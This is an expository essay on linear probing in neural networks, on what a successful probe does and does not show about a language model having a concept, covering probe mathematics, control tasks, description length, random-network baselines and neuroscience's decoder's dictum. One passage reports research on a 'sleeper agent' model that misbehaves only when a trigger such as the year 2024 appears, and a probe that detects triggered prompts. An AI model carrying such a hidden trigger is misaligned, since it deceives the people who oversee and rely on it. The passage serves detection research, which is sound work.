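# Does linearly decodable structure show that a neural network has a concept?

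## What is being claimed when a network is said to have a concept

Linear probing is a method for studying what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records its internal values, and trains a simple classifier to predict a human category from them. Researchers have probed for grammatical structure, the truth of statements, and the latitude and longitude of places. When a probe succeeds, they often conclude that the network represents the category, or even that it has the concept. How far the probe's success supports either conclusion depends on what "represents" and "has the concept" mean, and engineers and philosophers tend to use these terms differently.

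A simple example is the category "this text is French". In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes to identify whether a sentence was English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German from the internal activity of six language models. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a probe placed after the first layer recognised 99.7% of the French sentences. The activity at that point evidently carries information that distinguishes French from the other four languages. Understanding what that information is requires knowing how such a model works.

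### From tokens to predictions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each sequence, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the stored numbers that determine what it computes) to raise the probability of the token that follows in human-written text. The training text is not labeled by language, but after "Le chat dort sur le", a well-trained model still gives "canapé" a much higher probability than "couch".

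The computation begins by replacing each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. A stack of layers then revises these lists one layer at a time. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that the list at the last word can come to reflect the words before it. The other part, a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their results to what was already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ in two steps, leaving out some rescaling:

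h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) stands for the activations after layer ℓ, the list of numbers that a probe takes as input. It is the sum of the original embeddings and everything the attention and MLP parts have added up to that point. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds to it, and anything an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

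DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent model, has 43 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and each layer takes in a list of 4,096 numbers (DeepSeek, 2026). Such a list can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and most talk of "directions" in a network refers to a space of this kind. In the simplest design, which Llama-3.1-8B and the other models that Kim and Lee probed use, the list is the plain sum of earlier outputs. DeepSeek's model instead keeps four parallel streams and mixes them with learned weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes another design, in which each layer takes in a learned mixture of earlier outputs. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly to designs with several.

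After the last layer comes the unembedding, a linear map that turns the final activations into one score per vocabulary token. Each token y has its own list of weights u(y), its score is the weighted sum h·u(y), and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y | text) = exp(h·u(y)) / Σ exp(h·u(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′ in the vocabulary

At the last layer, the network itself computes weighted sums of its activations, much as a linear probe does. Several theorems about linear structure in language models start from this formula. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that these results therefore cover only the last layer.

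### The linear probe

A linear probe for French computes one number from the activations h:

score = w·h + b

The weights w are a list as long as h, and w·h means w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … , the sum of each activation times its weight. The constant b sets the threshold, and a positive score counts as "French". Suppose h had only three entries, with w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. A text with activations (1.5, 0.5, 4) would score 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe would classify it as French. A text with activations (0.2, 0.6, 4) would score 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 − 1 = −1.2, so the probe would classify it as not French. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far along that direction a text's activations lie.

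The researcher fits w and b to labelled examples while keeping the network's parameters fixed, then tests the probe on examples not used in the fitting. Kim and Lee used 5,000 training sentences and 2,500 test sentences per language. Their probe computed a score for each of five languages from the activations at the last token of the sentence, and predicted the language with the highest score. In Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on French was 20% before the first layer, the same as chance, and 99.7% after it. Accuracy rose because the activations at the last token reflect only that token until the first layer's attention step adds information from the rest of the sentence.

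The researcher fits the weights w, which are not part of the network, and the fitting procedure does not require any part of the network to compute w·h or anything like it. Kim and Lee did not change the activations to see what would happen, and they list such experiments as future work.

### Vehicles, contents and two senses of "representation"

Reports of successful probes often say that the network has a "feature" for French, but the word has two meanings. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which looks for single neurons that respond to French, defines a feature as "an interpretable property of the input". Barez and colleagues use the word for a geometric structure in the model's activation space. A researcher can therefore be right about the property of the text and wrong about the structure in the network, or the reverse.

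Philosophers distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, from the content, which is what that state is about. In a written note, the ink marks are the vehicle and the appointment they record is the content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the distinction to engineers because it separates the question of which contents a model represents from the question of which of its states carry them. As an example, they mention looking for the vehicle that encodes an input's language. In the French case, the candidate vehicle is a direction in the residual stream, or perhaps a single neuron, and the candidate content is that the text is French. The probe identifies the direction, but the word "French" comes from the researcher's labels for the sentences, which leaves open whether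 it also gives the content of the state.

"Representation" is ambiguous in a similar way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the engineer's sense as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation. In this sense, the activations after layer 1 represent a sentence's language simply because they encode it in a convenient form, and the question of whether they are correct does not come up. In the philosopher's more demanding sense, a representation is a state that can be right or wrong about something. A state that means "this text is French" is mistaken when the text is in Occitan, a related language of southern France, no matter how many words the two languages share.

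Landau and Keren do not object to the engineer's usage itself, only to arguments that use evidence about useful encodings to draw conclusions about what a model represents in the stronger sense. Williams and colleagues see a smaller gap between the two senses, since they presume that engineers chose the word because they already take the encodings to play a representational role. Landau and Keren's reading is safer for probing results, because Kim and Lee's accuracies would be the same even if no later layer used the language signal.

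### Five claims of increasing strength

The software engineer Sean Goedecke has a comparison that shows how much room there is between finding a pattern in a system and crediting the system with a concept. In Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, he explains that he cannot read German well enough to recognise verbs. A mind-reader fluent in German could still find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a German verb, by piecing together his reactions to various letter combinations. The pattern would exist, and he still would not know what a German verb looks like. "The network has the concept *French*" can likewise mean any of at least five things:

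1. Presence: the activations contain the information that the text is French, so that some procedure, however complicated, could recover it.
2. Linear decodability: a weighted sum of the activations recovers that information, on texts that played no part in fitting the weights.
3. Use: the network's own later computation depends on the information that the probe recovers.
4. Content: the state is about the text's being French, and is therefore mistaken when the text is not French.
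5. Possession: the network has the concept *French* to think with.

A person can consistently accept any one of these and reject the next.

To say that information is present in a network is a very weak claim, since the tokens of a French sentence already determine its language before the network computes anything. Whether a weighted sum can recover that information depends on how the activations are arranged. Suppose a layer has two activations that each take the value 0 or 1, and a text is French exactly when the two differ. The activations fully determine whether the text is French, but no linear probe can detect it. French texts would lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a probe would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Other texts would lie at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it would also need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. These two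 results contradict each other. Real models show milder versions of this problem. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Kim and Lee's linear probes recognised French with 84.9% accuracy on average across layers, while small non-linear networks trained on the same activations reached 90.2%.

French can also be linearly decodable from a network's activations without the network using that information. Suppose the activations carry traces of which words have occurred, including "le", "est" and "dans". A weighted sum of those traces will separate French from English very well, even if the later layers respond only to the individual words and never to the sum. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes it as well established that probing measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether the network causally uses it. In a related case, Qian and Scherrer's *Language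 Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that activations at the last position of a translation prompt clearly distinguished between closely related target languages, but changing the activations at that position did not change the output language. The network may still use the same information at another position.

Gurnee and colleagues give good evidence that a network uses a particular neuron, but the neuron's content is less clear. Working with Pythia, a family of open language models, they found neurons that are active on French text and almost nowhere else. When they fixed one such neuron at zero in the smallest model, its prediction error on French text rose by 8% on average, while other text was nearly unaffected. The small model's predictions therefore depend on this neuron, though in a model about a hundred times larger, the rise for one neuron was only 0.2%. But the French neuron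 also becomes active on French names in text that is not French. Those activations are errors if the neuron's content is "this text is French", but correct if it is something like "this word is associated with France". The rise in prediction error is consistent with both readings, and Gurnee and colleagues say that proving what the neuron responds to would first require answering what French is.

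The last gap is between having a state with the right content and having the concept. Qian and Scherrer checked the language of their models' outputs with fastText, a small program that sorts text by language. Its output "French" arguably has content, since the program is wrong when it gives that label to a passage of Catalan. But few people would say that fastText has the concept *French*. It cannot infer from its label that someone from Quebec could probably read the passage, or combine the label with anything else to form a new thought. On many theories, having a concept requires abilities like these. A current chatbot can display them all in conversation, but it remains open whether the state that the probe found contributes to them.

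The word "concept" alone does not show which of the five claims a writer means. Barez and colleagues require that a feature be "predictive of, and causally relevant to" the concept it corresponds to. A network with a French feature in their sense therefore meets the requirement of use, but their definition does not require that the feature could ever be mistaken. Each further claim needs its own evidence, which the following sections discuss.

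## Checking that a probe's success comes from the network

A probe can reach high accuracy for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned. It may have enough adjustable weights to fit almost any labels, or it may pick up something simpler in the text that tends to accompany the property it is meant to detect. Most checks compare the probe's score with that of a similar probe on a task, or a network, where there is nothing relevant to find.

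### The procedure

A small change in how a property is defined can reverse the result of a probing study. Lee and colleagues describe OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish white discs from black ones in its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy. The researchers then kept the same network and board positions but relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, and accuracy at the fourth of the model's seven layers rose to 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, layer, dataset and definition of the property.

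The researcher then labels a set of texts, records their activations at a chosen layer and position, fits the probe on some of them, and tests it on the rest, the held-out set. A careful researcher also tests the probe on shifted data, meaning texts that differ systematically from the training texts. For example, they might train a probe for French on news reports and test it on recipes or text messages.

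Barez and colleagues describe a test by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) in which the test prompts differed unusually widely from the training prompts. The model was a "sleeper agent", which misbehaves only when a trigger appears in its prompt, such as a statement that the year is 2024. The researchers derived a direction from prompts that contained neither the trigger nor any misbehaviour. In these prompts, someone asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and the answer is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Scores along this direction ranked triggered prompts above normal ones with an AUROC of over 99%, where 50% is chance, so the direction evidently captured more than peculiarities of the training prompts. But MacDiarmid and colleagues argued that triggered and normal activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The result is therefore good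 evidence that the detector works, but weaker evidence that the direction represents danger.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Accuracy on the training examples is poor evidence, and a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover lets us calculate how poor. A set of m points in n dimensions can be labelled plus or minus in 2^m ways. Let D(m, n) be the number of these labellings that a linear probe with a threshold can reproduce without error. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, so that no three lie on a line in two dimensions, no four lie on a plane in three, and so on.

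Now add one more point. For some labellings of the old points, the probe's boundary can move until it passes through the new point without changing any old label. A tiny further shift then gives the new point either label. For the remaining labellings, the old points already determine which side the new one falls on. A boundary that must pass through a given point has one degree of freedom fewer, so D(m, n−1) labellings allow both options. This gives the recursion that *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) sets out:

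D(m+1, n) = D(m, n) + D(m, n−1)

Its solution is

D(m, n) = 2 × [C(m−1, 0) + C(m−1, 1) + … + C(m−1, n)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same expression as an upper limit for any set of points, whether or not they are in general position. Four points in two dimensions allow 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two that no linear probe can fit are the labelling in which French texts are those whose two activations differ, and its reverse.

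The formula equals 2^m when m is at most n + 1, and half of 2^m when m is 2(n + 1). With 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit every labelling of 4,097 points and half of all labellings of 8,194. A researcher could label 4,000 texts by tossing a coin and find a direction that separates heads from tails perfectly. Beyond 8,194 points, the share of labellings that a probe can fit falls quickly, and for 10,000 points it is below one in 10^70.

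These figures are an upper limit for real data. Activations tend to cluster, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position. Still, many probing datasets are small enough for the problem to arise. The simple remedy is to test the probe on held-out texts, where a probe fitted to labels chosen by coin toss will be right about half the time. Kim and Lee measured their 99.7% for French on sentences that the probe had not seen, so Cover's theorem does not account for it.

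### Why the information is almost always present

A held-out test can establish that the activations carry information about the property. The text carried that information first, however, and no processing of the text can add to it. In symbols, if Y is the property and h the activations, then

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; text)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This holds even for facts that a reader would have to look up. The name "Lyon" fixes a latitude whether or not anyone who sees the name knows it.

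Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that standard decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chatbots, lose none of this information. With probability one, two different prompts produce different activations at the last token. Many researchers had assumed that a network discards some of the information, because several of its operations can map different inputs to the same output.

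In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the network's parameters. Because the network's operations are very smooth ("analytic"), this function is either zero for all parameter settings or zero only on a set that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one setting that gives the two prompts different activations. Random initial parameters therefore separate the prompts, and they show that the prompts stay separate after a finite number of ordinary training steps. An engineer could still make the activations identical, for instance by giving two tokens exactly the same embedding.

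The experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in about five billion pairs and found no two with the same last-token activations. They also wrote an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the activations at all its positions in one layer. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, taking 28 seconds on average. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are invertible only when inputs are restricted to the kind that models really receive, so they are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense.

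It follows that the last token's activations contain information about every property that the prompt determines. This is true before training as well as after, so it is not evidence of what a network has learned. Barez and colleagues say that low probe accuracy could mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough. For a property that the prompt determines, the theorem rules out the first explanation at the last token. At earlier positions the information can be missing, because the activations there reflect only the text up to that point. A probe can still show how accessible the information is. After the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for the closest pair of prompts in one of the tests were only 0.001 apart. A difference that small identifies the prompt in principle, but a simple classifier may be unable to use it.

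### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can do well on a held-out test by memorizing words that occur in both the training and test texts. For example, a part-of-speech probe that has memorized "walk" as a verb will usually label "walk" correctly in new sentences without detecting anything about the word's grammatical role. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses this example to explain why it reports more than raw accuracy.

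Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned every distinct word a random tag from the 45 real part-of-speech tags, and then labelled each occurrence of the word with that tag. No fact about grammar predicts these labels, so a probe can do well only by storing which word goes with which tag. They define selectivity as

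selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The network tested was ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks, which transformers have since displaced. A linear probe on its first layer tagged 97.2% of words correctly and reached 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was a tenth of a point more accurate, but its score was almost useless as evidence because it could do nearly as well with arbitrary tags. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy at 97.2%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

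Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover near the input, so probes on the first layer can rely on it more.

Later work questioned whether control tasks measure the right thing. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task unlike natural language, and that the best model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its method, which prompts the model for the answer instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the control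 task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. Activations that identify a word contain everything its control label depends on, so it is wrong to assume that they cannot contain information about random labels. A low selectivity therefore doesn't show whether the probe memorised anything on the real task, although a high one is good evidence that memorising words was not enough.

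High selectivity rules out only the shortcut that the control task imitates, so researchers have recently designed controls for the specific shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether copying those activations into another run would succeed. Copying worked more often for early positions, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but removes any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average gap in AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*,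 Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) define linear decodability as the amount by which a probe's held-out score exceeds the score on a matching control task. They measure it for 12 properties, ranging from word frequency to grammatical relations.

### Description length

Selectivity compares final scores and leaves out how much data or how large a probe was necessary to reach them. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and effort together by treating the probe as a means of compressing the labels. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 costs one bit, and one with probability 0.99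 costs about 0.0145. Bob does not start with the trained probe, so the total must cover that as well:

description length = cost of conveying the probe + sum of −log₂ p over all labels

Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. With the variational code, the total includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and weights whose exact values matter little take fewer bits. With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She sends a small batch of labels uncompressed, and she and Bob each train an identical probe on it. She uses this probe to compress the next batch, then both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until she has sent all the labels. The code is short if the probe learns the task from few examples.

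For ELMo's first layer, the variational code needed 85 kilobits for the real part-of-speech tags and 470 for random control tags, although the accuracies were only 5.6 points apart (97.5% and 91.9%). For the word embeddings below that layer, accuracy was higher on the control tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but the real tags still had the shorter description length (163 kilobits against 267). Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the control tags in eight of them, but the description length was never shorter for the control tags. The variational method also prunes neurons the probe does not need. For the first layer, it left 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers on the real task, and 272 and 260 on the control task.

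A short code shows that the labels follow a regularity that this type of probe can find easily. The network's later layers may find it more or less easily than the probe does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses compressibility as a criterion for whether a pattern is real, but Voita and Titov use it only to compare tasks and networks. Researchers still use their method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

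### Comparison with an untrained network

Besides running a control task, which replaces only the labels, researchers can keep the original labels and probe a network with random weights. Its layers have learned nothing, so whatever a probe decodes from them comes from their input and the way they are connected.

Probes on untrained networks often do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, and a linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, almost the same as on ELMo's trained second layer. The probe's selectivity was much lower on the untrained network, 20.6 against 31.4. Voita and Titov made a similar comparison with a different probe and dataset, and accuracy was 97.8% on a trained first layer and 95.7% on a random one. The difference in online code length was clearer, 192 kilobits for the trained layer against 294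 for the random one. The code for the embeddings alone was 462 kilobits, so even a random layer helped a great deal, presumably because it mixes information about neighbouring words into each position.

The same could be true of the French probe, whose accuracy rose sharply across the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B. An untrained attention step would also carry some information about earlier words to the last position, so the rise alone doesn't show that training the layer produced the signal. Probing the same model with random weights in that layer would show how much of the rise remains.

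*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain, and the standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The test trains one probe on the real network and one on each of B randomised copies, and then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

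With B = 100, the lowest possible value is about 0.01. The paper applies the test to three familiar probing tasks:

- **Sentiment of film reviews in BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google.** Probes on every trained layer did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.
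- **Latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160m.** Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of variation that the probe predicts) of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was far too large to be chance.

BERT may still encode something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. Each probe had only 900 training sentences for activations with 768 entries. By Cover's count, a probe can fit nearly any labelling of so few sentences, so the scores were probably noisy. BERT's advantage over the random copies also grew in later layers. The result for places is more informative. The geographical information is not an artefact, since training produced the embeddings too, but much of it is already in the embeddings of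 the tokens that make up place names. A researcher who reported only the probe's score at a late layer might conclude that the layers between the embeddings and that layer had computed it.

### Present practice

The accuracies from 2019 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest because they come from small models that few people still use, but the comparisons have become standard advice. Barez and colleagues recommend using control-task baselines and the simplest probe that will do, reporting results for every layer rather than only the best one, and repeating the experiment across random seeds and data splits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends uncertainty estimates and a comparison with randomised networks, and notes that several such comparisons require no more computation than running the model once. A probe that passes all these checks shows that the property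 is linearly decodable and that training helped make it so. Testing whether the network uses the information requires interventions, such as removing the decoded direction and observing the output.

| Sign of failure | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on training texts, chance on held-out texts | The probe memorised its labels, probably because there were too few examples for the number of dimensions. |
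| High accuracy on held-out texts, much lower on shifted data | The probe relies on a cue that accompanies the property only in the original data. |
| Nearly equal accuracy on the real task and the control task | Memorising words could explain the score. A smaller probe may give a clearer answer. |
| High accuracy, but a long description length | The probe needs many examples or many weights, so the regularity in the activations is weak. |
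| Equal accuracy on the embeddings alone | The tokens already give the property away, and the score is no evidence that later layers add anything. |
| Equal accuracy on an untrained network | The input and the architecture are enough to explain the score. |
| A non-linear probe succeeds where a linear one fails | Either the property is encoded non-linearly, or the probe computes it from other features. A different definition may be linearly decodable, as with the Othello discs. |
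| The ranking of layers changes with the random seed | The differences between layers are too small to interpret. |
| Low accuracy with every probe tried | These probes cannot reach the information. It may still be present. |

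## Why a linear readout is thought to matter

The activations at the last token contain everything that the prompt determines, so a successful linear probe mainly shows that the property is encoded in a format from which a weighted sum can recover it. Many researchers consider this format special because the next part of the network also begins by computing weighted sums.

### What the next component can read

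In the simplest kind of MLP, each hidden neuron computes

activation = max(0, w·h + b)

with its own weights w and constant b. This is the score of a linear probe, with negative scores set to zero. A neuron with the weights of the French probe would be active on French text and inactive on other text. An attention head also begins with weighted sums of the activations, some of which it copies from one position to another, and the unembedding consists of nothing but weighted sums. All three could therefore pick up a linearly decodable property in a single step.

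Information in other formats takes more steps to extract. Suppose again that a text is French exactly when two activations x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, differ. No single neuron can detect this, but two can if one computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and the other computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their sum is 1 for French texts and 0 for all others. An MLP has thousands of hidden neurons and adds up their outputs, so one transformer layer could recover the property even though no linear probe can. Linear decodability is therefore a good measure of what one neuron can detect, but it underestimates what a whole layer can.

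Neuroscientists made this argument before interpretability researchers did. In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) write that if a property is linearly decodable from a brain region, a neuron that receives enough of the region's activity could read it out. Neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit". For example, a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog produce different activity in the retina, so a decoder can tell those two pictures apart. But the retinal patterns for cats and dogs in general are so entangled that a linear decoder trained on some animals should fail on new ones. Later visual areas add no information about the picture, but they separate the two categories, which makes the information easier for the rest of the brain to use. If deep networks do something similar, finding the layer where a property becomes linearly decodable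 reveals part of what the network has accomplished.

### The decoder's dictum

Many neuroscientists have treated successful decoding as strong evidence of what the decoded activity represents. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) calls this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argues that it is false.

The argument for treating linear decoding as evidence of representation has four premises. Successful decoding shows that brain activity carries information about what the person is seeing or doing. If the brain represents something in a code, there must be some way to decode it. On a common view, a representation is a state that carries information in a format suited to use. Finally, a linear classifier is similar enough to the way the brain reads its own activity to stand in for it. If these premises hold, what a linear classifier can decode is probably something the brain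 represents.

The weak point is the last premise. Ritchie and colleagues accept that a linear classifier is about as simple as a neuron, but point out that it can still exploit information that no neuron uses. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy", because training will find almost any weighted sum that separates the conditions. Three cases from vision research support them:

- **Orientation.** Classifiers can decode the orientation of a striped pattern from brain scans of the primary visual cortex (V1). The cells that code for orientation form columns about 2 mm wide in humans, but a scan typically averages over blocks more than 2 mm on each side. The classifier must therefore be relying on something else, perhaps a slight bias in how the blocks sample the columns, or responses to the edges of the pattern. V1 does represent orientation, so the dictum gives the right answer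 here, but possibly for the wrong reason.
- **Motion.** Seymour and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1, so the better decoding result came from the less specialised area.
- **Face identity.** Recordings from single cells in macaques show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the animal is seeing. Dubois and colleagues could not decode identity from brain scans of the same areas.

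A correlation with behaviour is not enough to establish the dictum. In a shape-discrimination task, classifiers could decode the shape category from two visual regions, but decoding was better on correct trials in only one of them. This suggests that the brain does not use the other region's information for the task. But even information that correlates with behaviour may be unused, because one region can carry it in an unsuitable format while the brain relies on a version from another region.

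Ritchie and colleagues propose replacing the dictum with a test based on a psychological model of how people make decisions. Signal detection theory, for instance, predicts that people respond faster when the evidence lies further from the boundary between two answers. In two studies, Carlson, Ritchie and colleagues found that people categorised an object faster when their brain response to it lay further from a linear classifier's boundary. Reaction time depends on how the brain reads its own activity, so this result is evidence about the format the brain uses as well as the one the classifier uses. Ritchie and colleagues do not think such results are enough to establish what a brain region represents. An analogous study of a language model could test whether the model gives more probability to non-French words on French texts that lie close to the probe's boundary.

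Part of this critique does not apply to neural networks, because a brain scan blurs many cells together, while a researcher can record exactly the activations that a network's next layer receives. The orientation and face cases depend largely on that blurring. The objection that classifiers are greedy still applies, since a probe on 4,096 activations can be fitted from an even larger range of weighted sums than most classifiers of brain scans.

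The weights of a successful probe can also be misleading. Suppose one activation is s + n, where s is 1 for French and 0 otherwise and n is unrelated noise, and a second activation is just n. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers s perfectly. It gives the second activation as much weight as the first, although the second carries no information about French on its own. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same effect in brain scans. The direction a probe uses to decode a property may therefore differ from the direction along which the network encodes it.

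Later work mostly distinguishes decoding from representation. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, list use by later processes as a separate requirement for representation, which researchers must test causally. Weiskopf, in *What Decoding Can't Do*, argues that many decoding studies show only that brain activity is a reliable sign of a mental process, but seem to conclude that the activity carries out the process. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, is more favourable to the way neuroscientists use the word "representation". He argues that any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that reflect the structure of the world, because there are far too many possible inputs to memorise, and that the states found in brains and artificial networks qualify as genuine representations. Even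 if he is right, researchers still have to find out which of the many decodable properties these systems represent.

### Deriving linear structure from linear interfaces

Some components of a transformer read its activations linearly by design, whereas linear readout in the brain is a hypothesis. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) use this fact about transformers to try to explain why linear probes succeed. They assume that each layer adds its output to the residual stream, that the network applies the same parameters at every position, and that two "interfaces" are linear maps: the unembedding, and the step in which an attention head turns activations into what it copies. The first assumption does not hold as stated for designs that mix several residual streams, such as DeepSeek's.

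A feature f, in their sense, assigns a value to each text c, such as "French" or "not French". They call it communicable if different texts can share a value and a weighted sum of an interface's outputs recovers that value. For an unembedding matrix U, this means that there are weights φ and a function g such that

φ·(U h(c)) = g(f(c)) for every text c

Their theorem is that all the information in h relevant to f lies in one subspace, which is the same for every text. To prove it, note that the left-hand side equals w·h(c), where w = Uᵀφ. Any two French texts must therefore have the same value of w·h, so their values of h can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. For a property with two values, the subspace can be the single direction w.

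The argument is valid, but it assumes linear decodability. The theorem describes the shape of a feature that a linear interface can recover, but doesn't determine which features those are. The definition of "communicable" also requires only that suitable weights φ exist, not that the network computes the sum. With 128,000 tokens and 4,096 activations, an unembedding normally preserves all 4,096 dimensions, so every direction w equals Uᵀφ for some φ. Any property that a linear probe recovers perfectly at the last layer therefore counts as communicable, even if it makes no noticeable difference to the predicted token. The condition is stricter for an attention head. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head reduces 4,096 activations to 128 numbers before copying them, so any given head partly or wholly loses most directions that a probe might find.

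Saurez and colleagues also tested a network without one of the linear interfaces. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97 (keeping only remainders, as on a clock with 97 hours), with a small MLP in place of the unembedding. The MLP was right on about 95% of validation examples, but a linear probe on the same activations was right on only about 20%, where guessing would give about 1%. In some runs with other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. This is good evidence that training does not always produce linear structure when the readout is non-linear. It also bears on the next section's topic, accounts that derive linearity from the training objective.

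In a second set of tests, they compared the activations for a name, such as "France", with those for descriptions that omit it, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In Llama-3-8B, the name was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. Using the names' activations as directions, with no training, they classified descriptions of countries with 83% accuracy. In GPT-2 Small, the same method reached only 25% on six classes of animal. These accuracies come from the best head in each model, so a typical head would do worse. The tests support the idea that different ways of expressing a concept share a direction, but any account of linear structure would predict that, whether or not it attributes the structure to the interfaces.

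Lee and colleagues report that experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. In a 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. This fits the architectural explanation poorly, because if the unembedding made features linear, linear structure should be clearest just before it. The attention heads of later layers also read their input linearly, which may partly explain the discrepancy, but Lee and colleagues list it as an open problem.

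### What follows from a linear reader, and what does not

The architectural argument does support an inference in one direction, from what later components compute to what is linearly decodable. If a later neuron or attention head computes a weighted sum v·h that distinguishes French texts from others, then French is linearly decodable, because v is itself a successful probe. So if no linear probe can find French at a layer, no single weighted sum computed from that layer can distinguish French texts from others.

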